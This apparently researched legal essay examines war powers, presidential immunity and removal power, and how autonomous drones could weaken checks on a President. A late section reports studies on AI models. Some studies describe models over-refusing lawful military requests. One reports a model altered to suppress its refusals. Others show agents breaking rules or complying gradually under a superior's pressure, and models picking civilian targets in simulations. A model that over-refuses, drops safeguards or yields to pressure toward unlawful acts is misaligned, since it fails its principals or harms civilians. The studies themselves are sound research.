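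*Chadha* did not concern war, and the Court has never ruled on the withdrawal clause. But a concurrent resolution does not go to the President, so the same reasoning probably applies. Congress responded by creating a faster procedure for joint resolutions, which the President can veto. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a President with 34 loyal senators can continue a war that most of Congress wants to end. The 60-day clock therefore matters more, because it requires no vote to end a war. But it runs only if there are hostilities.

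### Libya, 2011

American and allied forces began attacking Libyan government forces on March 19, 2011, to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. President Obama reported the operation to Congress two days later. On April 4 the United States handed command to NATO and moved to a supporting role, mainly refueling aircraft and providing intelligence. It still bombed air defenses and used Predator drones against selected targets. By May 20, the sixtieth day after the report, the United States had not withdrawn and Congress had not voted to authorize the operation.

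The administration's lawyers disagreed about whether this was lawful. *2 Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate* (Savage, 2011) reports that the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, Caroline Krass, advised that the operation amounted to hostilities. Obama accepted the opposite view, held by the White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh.

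Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. In his testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), he started from a definition that executive branch lawyers had given Congress in 1975, under which hostilities generally means that American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. He then gave four reasons why the operation in Libya fell short:

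- **Limited mission:** American forces supported a NATO operation to protect civilians, under a United Nations resolution.
- **Limited exposure:** there were no American casualties, no significant threat of them and no active exchanges of fire.
- **Limited risk of escalation:** the operation was unlikely to grow into a conflict with many US ground troops, major casualties, sustained combat or a wider area.
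- **Limited means:** allies flew most of the strikes, and the United States had dropped a tiny fraction of the munitions it used in Kosovo in 1999.

Koh said that the answer might have been different if any of these factors had been absent or present to a different degree. In his written answers to Senator Richard Lugar, published as *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), he also accepted that Congress may constitutionally impose a 60-day limit. His case therefore depended on the meaning of "hostilities" in the Resolution.

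Most senators on the committee disputed Koh's analysis, and Bob Corker, a Republican, called it "narrow" and "cute", according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011). Lugar objected that the House report on the 1973 bill said its drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they thought it somewhat broader. Koh conceded that the United States was in an armed conflict in Libya under international law, but insisted that whether there were "hostilities" under the Resolution was a separate question.

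Lugar had the better argument about what the drafters meant. Koh's best evidence was how Presidents had since applied the Resolution. The Reagan administration denied that there were hostilities in Lebanon even after attacks had killed four Marines, and did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada, where nearly 20 Americans died. But these precedents mostly show Presidents interpreting a limit on their own power. Koh could also cite congressional leaders of both parties who thought Obama had complied, which made it harder to claim that he was defying Congress.

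### The boat strikes of 2025

The Trump administration used a narrower argument for its attacks on suspected drug boats. Trump reported the first attack, on September 2, 2025, to Congress two days later. By November 3, 60 days after the report, the military had carried out at least 14 attacks and killed more than 60 people, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*.

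Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a group of lawmakers that the attacks were not hostilities, Lyngaas reports in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*. A senior official defended this position in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, saying that the strikes mostly used unmanned aircraft launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. Even on the broadest reading, the official said, the Resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way".

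Koh counted the Predator drone strikes as part of the force the United States was using, and argued that the total was small. The official's statement on the boat strikes relied mainly on the safety of American personnel, and no allied command or United Nations mandate limited that mission. The full legal argument may cover more, but the administration had not released the Office's opinion on the boat strikes when Just Security wrote about the Office's separate memo on Venezuela. The strikes continued after the deadline and after the departure of Admiral Holsey, who had reportedly questioned them.

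### The Iran war of 2026

The administration could not call the war with Iran safe for Americans. By late July, the war had killed at least 18 US troops and wounded more than 430, while Iran's health ministry counted more than 3,500 Iranian dead, according to Common Dreams' *House Again Votes to Stop Trump’s Iran War*. The argument was instead about the War Powers Resolution's time limit. The war began on February 28, and Trump reported it on March 2, so the deadline was May 1.

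*Trump is supposed to get Congress’ approval* (Rimmer, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators on April 30 that the ceasefire, which had begun in early April, meant the clock "pauses or stops". The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated" (Fox News, *Congress ignores key deadline as Republicans ready 'restraint' on Trump's war*, 2026). The Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and Senator Tim Kaine replied that Americans would call it war if another country did the same to them.

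The Resolution does not mention pauses. If a ceasefire ended the 60-day count and new fighting began another, a President could fight for 59 days, stop briefly and start again. The administration has since told Congress at times that hostilities had paused and then restarted, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*.

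On June 23 the Senate approved a House-passed concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the war with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both chambers had done so under the 1973 War Powers Resolution. Trump ignored the resolution, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that the White House disputed the resolution's validity, and that administrations of both parties have disputed the validity of the procedure.

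The June count comes from DeCamp (2026), in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, and the House's September count from Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). Congress has voted on Iran many more times, but these votes show how close the two sides were:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For | Against |
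|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| July 23 | House | 214 | 208 |
| July 23 | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| September | House | 220 | 204 |
| September 24 | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| November 19 | Senate | 48 | 51 |

None of these majorities was close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who supported the September measure, opposed the one in November because it would not go to the President and was "just a statement from Congress". Doubts about the legal force of such a resolution can therefore reduce support for it in Congress as well as weaken it after it passes.

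Opponents of the war also turned to the courts. In July Representative Gregory Meeks filed a measure that would require the Speaker to sue over the June resolution, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*. On September 24 NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, asked a federal court to declare the war unconstitutional. No ruling had been reported by early December. Courts have usually dismissed such cases because they considered the dispute a political question or because the plaintiffs could not show that the war had injured them personally. NIAC Action bases its claim of injury on harm to its members' relatives in Iran.

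Automation would remove one group of possible plaintiffs, the soldiers ordered to fight. During the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court agreed to consider a challenge from soldiers ordered to Vietnam, although it ruled against them. If drones were sent instead, an engineer working safely in the United States would have trouble showing a comparable injury.

### Koh's factors in an autonomous war

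Suppose a President sends a thousand autonomous drones against a country with no long-range weapons. The drones launch from distant ships and attack the country's army every day for six months, killing 5,000 people with no American casualties.

The exposure of US forces would be close to zero even if the drones killed 50,000 people. Part of the risk of escalation would also disappear, because Koh measured it partly by the chance of major casualties and a large American ground presence. The drones could fight across the whole country without adding to either. The 1975 definition might not apply, since the enemy would be shooting at machines or might be unable to shoot back.

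A President's lawyer could go further and argue that drones are equipment, so sending them does not introduce "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities. That seems strained while sailors are launching them. But Koh thought "introduction" into hostilities suggested a concern with danger to American troops. He contrasted it with the clause on withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which covers forces "engaged in hostilities", as they can be from a safe distance. On this reading, a remote war might escape the 60-day clock and fall only under the withdrawal clause, which *Chadha* weakened.

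Koh's defenders can reply that he relied on all four factors together. The imagined campaign would use far more than limited means, and Koh contrasted Libya with the 78-day bombing of Kosovo, in which NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties. Sustained combat and a growing battlefield also count toward escalation, whether people or machines do the fighting. And an enemy with missiles could attack American ships and bases in return, as Iran's retaliation has shown.

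This is a fair reading of Koh, and it implies that the six-month campaign should start the clock. But the President's own lawyers apply the test. The official who defended the boat strikes emphasized American safety, and a later administration could do the same for a larger campaign unless a court or Congress stopped it. A smaller campaign would be a harder case even under Koh's test. If fifty drones killed a few people each week for a year, each attack might look limited, although the total number of deaths could reach hundreds.

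Another defense is that the 1973 Congress mainly wanted to protect American troops and avoid another Vietnam, so the Resolution was not meant to cover a war without troops. Koh made a version of this argument about Libya. But the Resolution's stated purpose is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the President applies to the use of armed forces, regardless of who might die. Congress could treat danger to soldiers as a sign of war because a long war without soldiers at risk was hardly possible in 1973.

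### The power of the purse

Congress still controls military spending, whether or not an operation legally counts as hostilities. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the November resolution because he thought current operations against Iran were not legally hostilities, but he indicated that he could support cutting off money for offensive operations. If a President needs new funds, a majority in either chamber can refuse them, and the President cannot use a veto to obtain them.

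On December 1, Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed to do this through the stopgap bill needed by December 11 to keep the government open. Their amendment would bar the use of Pentagon funds for force against Iran until Congress authorized it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026). It exempts defense against attacks, intelligence work, some support for allies and the evacuation of Americans. In return, Democrats might agree to fund replacement munitions. The administration wanted about $70 billion, but Duckworth was open to $48 billion, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said he would "like to think" a deal was possible, according to Rainey's *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That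 Restricts Iran War* (2026).

Withholding funds can shut down the government or leave troops short of defensive weapons, and a President may call almost any attack defensive. *Democrats' Plan to End Funding for Iran War* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a policy expert who said it was hard to write language that an administration "can't drive a truck through". Senator Peter Welch warned that the President can also move money within the Pentagon.

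An autonomous force could delay the effect of Congress's power to cut off funds. The Pentagon estimated that the Iran war had cost $48.3 billion by November 13. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 each, 10,000 drones would cost $500 million, about 1 percent of that sum. A President might find that much in existing accounts, or use drones that Congress had already funded for another purpose. A ban on using any funds for a particular war would cover those drones too, but Congress would have to enact it over a likely veto or attach it to a bill the President needs.

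### Definitions that would cover remote force

The Duckworth amendment avoids the argument over hostilities. It would treat any American "military operation or activity" against Iran, including the naval blockade, as a use of force, according to Banner and Backbone. The definition does not depend on where American troops are or whether anyone can shoot at them, so it would cover an attack by autonomous drones. But it applies only to Iran and to the money the amendment restricts. The broad wording has also met resistance from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, who asked for the blockade language to be "finely tuned".

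In 2021, Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act, which did not become law. It would have changed the general rule by defining hostilities to include lethal force used by or against US forces, even remotely or intermittently. That definition would have covered drone strikes like those on the boats in 2025. The bill would also have shortened the clock to 20 days and automatically cut off funding when the time ran out.

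Its reference to "forces" could still let someone argue that a drone is only equipment. Congress could avoid this by covering lethal force from any weapon under American control. But that definition would also start the clock when a ship's gun shot down a single missile, so it would need an exception for brief self-defense. Senator Jacob Javits, a sponsor of the 1973 law, defended leaving the term "hostilities" vague because he thought some judgment had to be left to the President.

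A threshold could preserve some of that judgment without depending on American casualties. For example, the clock might start after a set number of attacks, or after attacks on more than a few days in any 60-day period. A President could stay just below it, but Congress could count the attacks if he had to report them. Congress would also need a way to enforce the deadline, because Trump continued the Iran war past May 1 even though few people doubted that it had begun with hostilities.

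## Presidential immunity, removal power and control of legal advice

The War Powers Resolution sets no punishment for a President who ignores it. Criminal law punishes murder and conspiracy, but in 2024 the Supreme Court sharply limited its use against former Presidents. The justices did not mention the people who carry out a President's orders. Most lawyers think prosecutors can still charge those people, but an autonomous force would need fewer of them.

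### The immunity ruling

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump for trying to overturn the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core powers, which the Constitution gives to him alone. For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge poses no "dangers of intrusion on the authority and functions of the Executive Branch". He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

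Official acts include anything "not manifestly or palpably beyond" the President's authority. When deciding whether an act was official, a judge may not ask about the President's motives or call the act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a law that applies to everyone.

The Court also barred prosecutors from using testimony or private records of the President or his advisers to examine an act for which he is immune, even when they charge him with something else. Justice Sotomayor (2024), dissenting in *Trump v. United States*, imagined a President who says in an official speech that he will stop a rival from passing a bill no matter what it takes, and then privately hires a hitman to kill the rival. She wrote that hiring the hitman would be an unofficial act, but the murder indictment could not use the speech to prove intent. The majority would let prosecutors point to the public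 record to show that an official act took place, but Sotomayor thought this did not solve the problem. Justice Barrett joined all of the majority opinion except the part on evidence.

The justices sent most of the charges back to the trial court to separate official acts from unofficial ones. After Trump won the 2024 election, the Justice Department dropped the case because its policy is not to prosecute a sitting President. The trial court therefore never applied the new rules to those charges.

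Congress can still impeach and remove a President, though conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Courts can order his subordinates to stop an unlawful operation if someone with a right to sue does so in time.

### Whether a military order is a core power

Sotomayor's best-known example is military: "Orders the Navy's Seal Team 6 to assassinate a political rival? Immune." She gave the same answer for a President who organizes a military coup to stay in office. She did not need to show that military command is a core power, because she thought prosecutors could almost never overcome the presumptive immunity.

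The majority accused the dissenters of "fear mongering" and of a "tone of chilling doom", WHYY reports. It stressed that it had finally decided little, mainly that Trump was immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials. This reply does not answer the assassination example. Above the Law (2024), a legal commentary site, complained that the majority had not addressed whether a commander in chief's power extends to killings within the United States.

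If military command is a core power, the President is absolutely immune for the order to kill his rival. The Constitution makes him alone commander in chief, which supports treating command as a core power. But Congress also has constitutional powers over the armed forces, and the Court said its reasons for absolute immunity do not extend to areas where the President shares authority with Congress. On that reasoning, most military orders should get only presumptive immunity.

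A court could also find that no President has authority to have a rival killed, which would make the order unofficial. This seems the most natural result for an undisguised murder. That finding is harder to reach if the President calls the rival a terrorist, because the judge is not allowed to ask whether he really believed it.

The rule on motives matters even more for an order to close the Capitol. Presidents have lawfully sent troops to protect Washington, so the order looks official. It is a crime because its purpose is to stop a vote, but a judge may not consider that purpose when deciding whether the act is official.

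At the oral argument, Justice Samuel Alito said that military law forbids members of SEAL Team 6 to obey unlawful orders. This is reassuring only as long as the President needs people to carry out such orders.

### Liability of subordinates and the pardon power

A soldier who killed the President's rival on the President's order could face a court-martial or an ordinary murder trial, and the order would not excuse him if it was manifestly unlawful. Civil courts have held officers responsible for obeying a President since *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress had authorized the Navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to also seize ships coming from those ports. Captain George Little seized a Danish ship under these instructions, and the Supreme Court made him pay damages to its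 owners because the President could not authorize a seizure that Congress had not. Congress later reimbursed him.

Law professors Zachary Price and Jack Goldsmith argue that this kind of liability limits the damage of the immunity ruling, since a President usually needs subordinates who will risk prosecution. Trevor Morrison, a former dean of New York University's law school, disagrees where core powers are concerned. In *All the President's Men* (2025), he argues that subordinates who carry out a President's order use his power, not their own, so Congress cannot regulate their use of a power if it cannot regulate his.

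Morrison writes mainly about investigations and prosecutions, which the Court treated as core powers, and he thinks constitutional rights and the courts' authority may limit the result. If a future court also treated military command as a core power, his reasoning could protect the SEALs as well as the President. This classification therefore matters more for subordinates than for the President, who has at least presumptive immunity for official orders either way.

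Even if prosecutors can charge subordinates, the President can pardon them. He can pardon any federal crime, including a military one, even before anyone is charged. In 2019 Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army lieutenant serving 19 years for murder after he ordered his soldiers to fire on unarmed Afghans. A President cannot pardon a crime before it happens, but he can promise beforehand to pardon it. Pardoning is a core power, so he would probably be immune for granting the pardon even if the promise had persuaded someone to kill.

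Pardons do not cover state crimes. If soldiers killed the rival in Virginia, the state could charge them with murder, though they might claim immunity as federal officers doing what federal law authorized. Washington is not in a state, and the President can pardon crimes under its local law, so he could pardon everyone who took part in an attack on the Capitol.

### Who could still face prosecution in an autonomous force

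Suppose the President wants to keep Congress out of the Capitol. If he used soldiers, he would need a battalion, and each soldier would have to consider the risk of prison. If he used drones, and one aide entered the order, the threat of prosecution would have to deter that aide, because it can't deter the drones and there may be nobody else between the President and the act.

One could answer that the law can still reach the people who built, configured and deployed the drones. But federal law generally requires that an accomplice intend to help with the crime and know of it early enough to back out. The people involved would differ greatly in what they knew:

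| Person | What he probably knew | Risk of prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Aide who enters the order | The target and perhaps the purpose | High |
| Commander who makes the drones available | That the President wants them near the Capitol | Depends on whether he knew why |
| Officer who removes a setting that keeps drones away from the Capitol | That the drones can now go there | Depends on what he was told |
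| Engineer who wrote the targeting software two years earlier | Nothing about the operation | Very low |

The engineer's company may face little risk from civil suits either. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier can usually defeat a claim of defective design if it followed precise specifications that the government had approved and warned the government of dangers it knew about. Drones that closed the Capitol as ordered would have worked as intended, so they would not be defective in the ordinary sense.

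Automation could make prosecution more effective against the few people still involved in carrying out orders. After a massacre by a large unit, investigators may struggle to establish who fired. A drone system can record who entered the order and who changed the settings, and an aide who knows this has more reason to refuse an illegal order. The same records might be useless against the President, because the Supreme Court has limited the use of evidence about official acts.

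The threat of prison is therefore weaker overall, although some individuals might feel it more. A President could privately promise one aide a pardon, but could hardly promise the same to a thousand soldiers without it becoming public.

### Unitary executive theory and the removal cases

An aide or official who refuses may lose his job before he faces any legal question. Unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives the President control of all executive power, including the power to remove executive officers. Its supporters rely on the opening words of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in one President. The Supreme Court has moved toward this view, though not steadily:

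| Case | Official | Could Congress restrict removal? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Perkins* (1886) | Naval cadet engineer | Yes |
| *Myers v. United States* (1926) | Postmaster | No, it could not require the Senate's consent |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | Member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes |
| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | Independent prosecutor | Yes |
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) | Members of an accounting board | No, not with two layers of protection |
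| *Seila Law* (2020) | Sole head of a consumer finance agency | No |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | Member of the FTC | No |
| *Trump v. Cook* (2026) | Governor of the Federal Reserve | Yes |

The two 2026 cases both came out on June 29. In March 2025, Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld the firing 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

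Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officers who use executive power are using the President's power. He argued that if the President cannot remove them, they need not answer to him, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which debated the removal power in 1789 and worded its laws on the assumption that the President could already remove department heads.

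Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that early opinion on it was divided. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes her as saying that the majority had turned the President's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Her description goes further than the holding. *Slaughter* lets a President dismiss an official who refuses an illegal order, but it does not make the order legal, and Roberts wrote that the President is "not all powerful".

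*Slaughter* changes little for the Secretary of Defense and the officials who approve autonomous weapons, since the President could already remove the civilians among them. It matters more for any new official Congress might put between the President and the weapons. If Congress gave a commissioner the only signing key for drone software and let the President remove her only for misconduct, then under *Slaughter* the President could probably still dismiss her for refusing to sign, because controlling the military's weapons is almost certainly executive power.

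The statute that protects officers' commissions in peacetime is a harder case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open how its reasoning applies to inferior officers, who work under a superior other than the President. *Perkins* supports the statute because it involved a Navy cadet, but the Secretary of the Navy had appointed him, whereas the President appoints officers today. Whether or not the statute is valid, a President can remove an officer from a command without revoking the commission.

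### Barron and Lederman on the commander in chief

Control over who serves is separate from control over what the forces may do. Some executive branch lawyers have claimed that the President, as commander in chief, may disregard laws that interfere with how he conducts a war. In memos of 2002 and 2003, for example, the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the interrogation of enemy prisoners.

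David Barron and Martin Lederman, law professors who had worked in the Justice Department, challenged this claim in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008). Their title comes from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952), where the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a President acts against the will of Congress, and that the President can then prevail only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

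Barron and Lederman found little evidence that the founders put the conduct of war beyond Congress's reach. Congress regulated military operations from the beginning, including through the statute in Captain Little's case. Presidents complained about some of these laws, but until the middle of the twentieth century they rarely claimed a right to break them. The one firm limit Barron and Lederman accept is that Congress cannot place someone else above the President in command of the forces.

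Their opponents answer that a legislature cannot run a battle. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns", though his remark was not part of the Court's holding. It fits a law ordering an attack on a particular hill tomorrow, because that law would take over the commander's job. It is a weaker objection to a law forbidding autonomous weapons to fire inside the United States without two officers' consent, which would be a general rule made in advance, much like the laws that Barron and Lederman describe. Barron and Lederman have the stronger case for rules of that kind, though a President's lawyers would probably resist even those.

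### Military lawyers and Executive Order 14215

Most legal disputes about force never reach a court, so government lawyers usually settle them. Their advice works as a check because commanders want assurance that they will not be prosecuted. Commanders can refuse to carry out an attack if a lawyer calls it unlawful, or cite the lawyer's approval as a defense if they go ahead. The Justice Department's secret opinion on the boat strikes reportedly concluded that the personnel involved would not be exposed to prosecution.

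Each service's senior military lawyer is its Judge Advocate General. In 2003 several of these officers and their deputies objected to the Justice Department's view of interrogation, but Pentagon officials followed it. Congress responded in 2004 by forbidding any "officer or employee" of the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice of the Judge Advocates General or of the lawyers who advise commanders. The law does not require anyone to follow that advice. When President George W. Bush signed it, he declared that he would interpret it consistently with the power of the Attorney General and the Pentagon's general counsel to bind military lawyers.

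On February 21, 2025, Hegseth moved to replace the Judge Advocates General, removing those of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's had already retired. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". A Secretary may reasonably want advisers he trusts, and these officers do not personally review most strikes. But they supervise the lawyers who do, and a young lawyer who saw them dismissed might hesitate before telling a commander that an attack is illegal. The 2004 law did not prevent the removals because it does not protect the officers' posts.

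Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14215, which mainly tightens White House control of independent agencies. It also makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". An employee may not present a contrary interpretation of the law as the government's position unless the President or the Attorney General authorizes it.

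Part of this was familiar, since executive agencies have long treated the Attorney General's opinions as binding. The reference to the President's own opinions is more striking, because it lets a President who gives an order also settle whether it is lawful. The executive order takes its definition of "employees" from a civil service statute that does not include people in uniform. Military lawyers may therefore fall outside it, but the Pentagon's general counsel and the civilian officials who buy and approve weapons are covered.

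The order does not bind the courts either. A later court-martial could still convict a soldier who obeyed a manifestly unlawful command, whatever the Attorney General had advised. But a written opinion from the Attorney General that the command was lawful would make it much harder to prove that the soldier should have known it was unlawful.

### Whose reading of the law a weapon would follow

Engineers might try to replace the soldier's judgment by programming a weapon to obey only lawful orders. Suppose the President orders a hundred drones to close the Capitol, and the Attorney General writes that a law on insurrections permits it. The Pentagon's general counsel disagrees, the courts have not ruled, and Congress is due to vote in an hour.

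If the drones treat the Attorney General's opinions as final, they will close the Capitol. If they are programmed to follow court rulings, they will have no ruling to apply, so someone must have decided in advance whether they obey or refuse when the law is disputed. The drones could instead assess the order's legality themselves, as a soldier does. That might stop the operation, but it would also let software overrule elected civilians on a difficult legal question, and the result would depend on how its developers had trained it.

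A fixed rule against operating drones near the Capitol would avoid the need to interpret the law during a crisis. But it would also keep them away if armed attackers seized the building and Congress wanted help. Someone would still have to be able to change the rule when the law changed.

For now, the person who decides how the drones' software interprets the law would probably work for the President. The civilian officials who write the drones' requirements are employees covered by Executive Order 14215, and NSPM-11 aims to prevent a supplier from blocking the drones' use. Unless Congress specifies whose interpretation the software must follow, a drone that obeys the law would most likely follow the interpretation of the President's lawyers.

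## Proposals for restoring checks in an automated force

Reformers have proposed designing the machines to refuse some orders, dividing the authority to activate them, keeping records that nobody can alter, and requiring human judgment by law. The hardest case for all of these proposals is a President who orders a hundred drones to keep Congress out of the Capitol.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

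In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents to obey the law. They focus on agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. In a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are so loyal that they will break the law for the person they serve.

The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent must still obey the law, so an employer cannot make a crime legal by delegating it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that an AI agent should likewise refuse an illegal action, even when the action would serve whoever it acts for. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents will do this before giving them any official power.

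In a drone force, the software that assigns targets could check each order before passing it on. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, suggest several independent systems, each making one determination. One might verify the target while another weighs civilian harm. They would also have the machine assess the commander's motives and reject even a lawful order if it detected revenge or self-preservation.

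Such a machine might refuse to fire on prisoners, because the crime is evident from the order itself. It would be less likely to refuse the Capitol order if the President's staff described the members of Congress as armed attackers, because it would have only the information its sensors and operators supplied. A President could also replace the software. The military weakens each company's power to enforce its own limits by buying models from several companies, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

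The main objection is that a machine able to refuse orders gives programmers a veto over commanders and may block force that is lawful and urgently needed. Grimal and Pollard compare such a machine to the system that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft. They acknowledge that a malfunction in a system of that kind led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

Defenders can reply that companies need not write the rules. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that the authority to set limits on national security AI belongs with Congress. Suppliers also have a reason to prefer this, because an appeals court has treated Anthropic's training of Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulation. An order the machine refuses could also go to a second official, who could override the refusal under his own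 name. The machine could then delay an order but not veto it, though the protection would depend on the second official.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on legitimate targets, so a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. A machine that applies force to the full extent the law allows would remove that choice. The paper's argument concerns war, but it also applies to coups. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, some tank crews changed sides without first deciding whether their orders were legal.

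Holland Michel argues in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that if a machine prevents a commander from breaking the law, the commander has not really complied with it, because he has lost the ability to choose. In a single attack, the practical result may be the same as if he had chosen to comply. But a commander who expects the machine to catch unlawful orders may stop checking them himself.

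### Tests of whether language models refuse

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to military requests. Their results are more relevant to planning and command software than to the small computers that guide drones.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on lawful requests. Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a soldier might legitimately ask but a model might treat as unsafe. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then separated refusals from evasive answers and gaps in knowledge. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 percent of the questions and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent.

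The veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models. Still, the results support the objection that a model that refuses requests may fail a soldier with a lawful need.

A model's refusals can be fragile. EdgeRunner modified one of its own models to suppress refusals, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 percent. Commanders with legitimate questions would welcome that, but a leader who controls the software could try the same modification on a model that refuses unlawful orders.

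*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, reported far fewer refusals and also scored how well the models' answers complied with the law:

| Model | Requests refused | Legal compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.0 percent for compliance. *WARBENCH* concludes that a model's refusal rate is unrelated to its legal compliance. The two models in the table are too similar to establish that alone, but they show that the model that refuses more is not necessarily more lawful. Decisions were also much worse in cities and mountains, and when one side was far stronger than the other.

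A model can choose an unlawful target without receiving an unlawful order. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models act as agents in multi-turn simulated conflicts. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall infers that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. On that view, a procurement office makes part of a decision that people associate with commanders.

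*From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) proposes that a model should decline any request that would violate humanitarian law. The model would also have to keep declining when a superior insists, which is a harder test. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), researchers gave agents rules to follow in a workplace setting. Compliance with the rules fell sharply in every model once a manager authorized a breach. Instructing the agents to resist improper pressure made them substantially more likely to refuse a later order from the manager.

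*Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* adapts Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful shocks. It warns that models may resist at first but gradually comply as pressure increases, so a test with a single request can miss the failure. Neither study involved a military command, but both give reason to doubt that a model would keep refusing a President.

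Models can also defer too much to rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether 18 model configurations would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of these requests. In 57.5 percent of cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule, but this often did not change their answer. After an unlawful seizure of power, such models might refuse to help officials evade the new ruler's orders. The study did not test that situation, and it used another model to classify the responses.

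Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from military doctrine, because existing safety tests did not check whether models follow the rules of real operations. No result so far justifies relying on a model's refusal as the only check on an unlawful order.

### Authorization divided between key-holders

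Congress could require several people to agree before anyone activates a large force or changes its instructions, rather than rely on a machine's judgment. Engineers could enforce this by splitting the key that signs commands into three shares, so that signing a command takes at least two of them. The drones would reject any command without a valid signature. Some early nuclear locks worked similarly, with two people each knowing half of the code.

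Suppose an under secretary, a general and a deputy inspector general each hold a share. Each of them refuses an unlawful activation 80 percent of the time. Each also fails to approve a lawful one 5 percent of the time, through misjudgment or because nobody can reach him. With these invented figures, and if the three decide independently, the results are:

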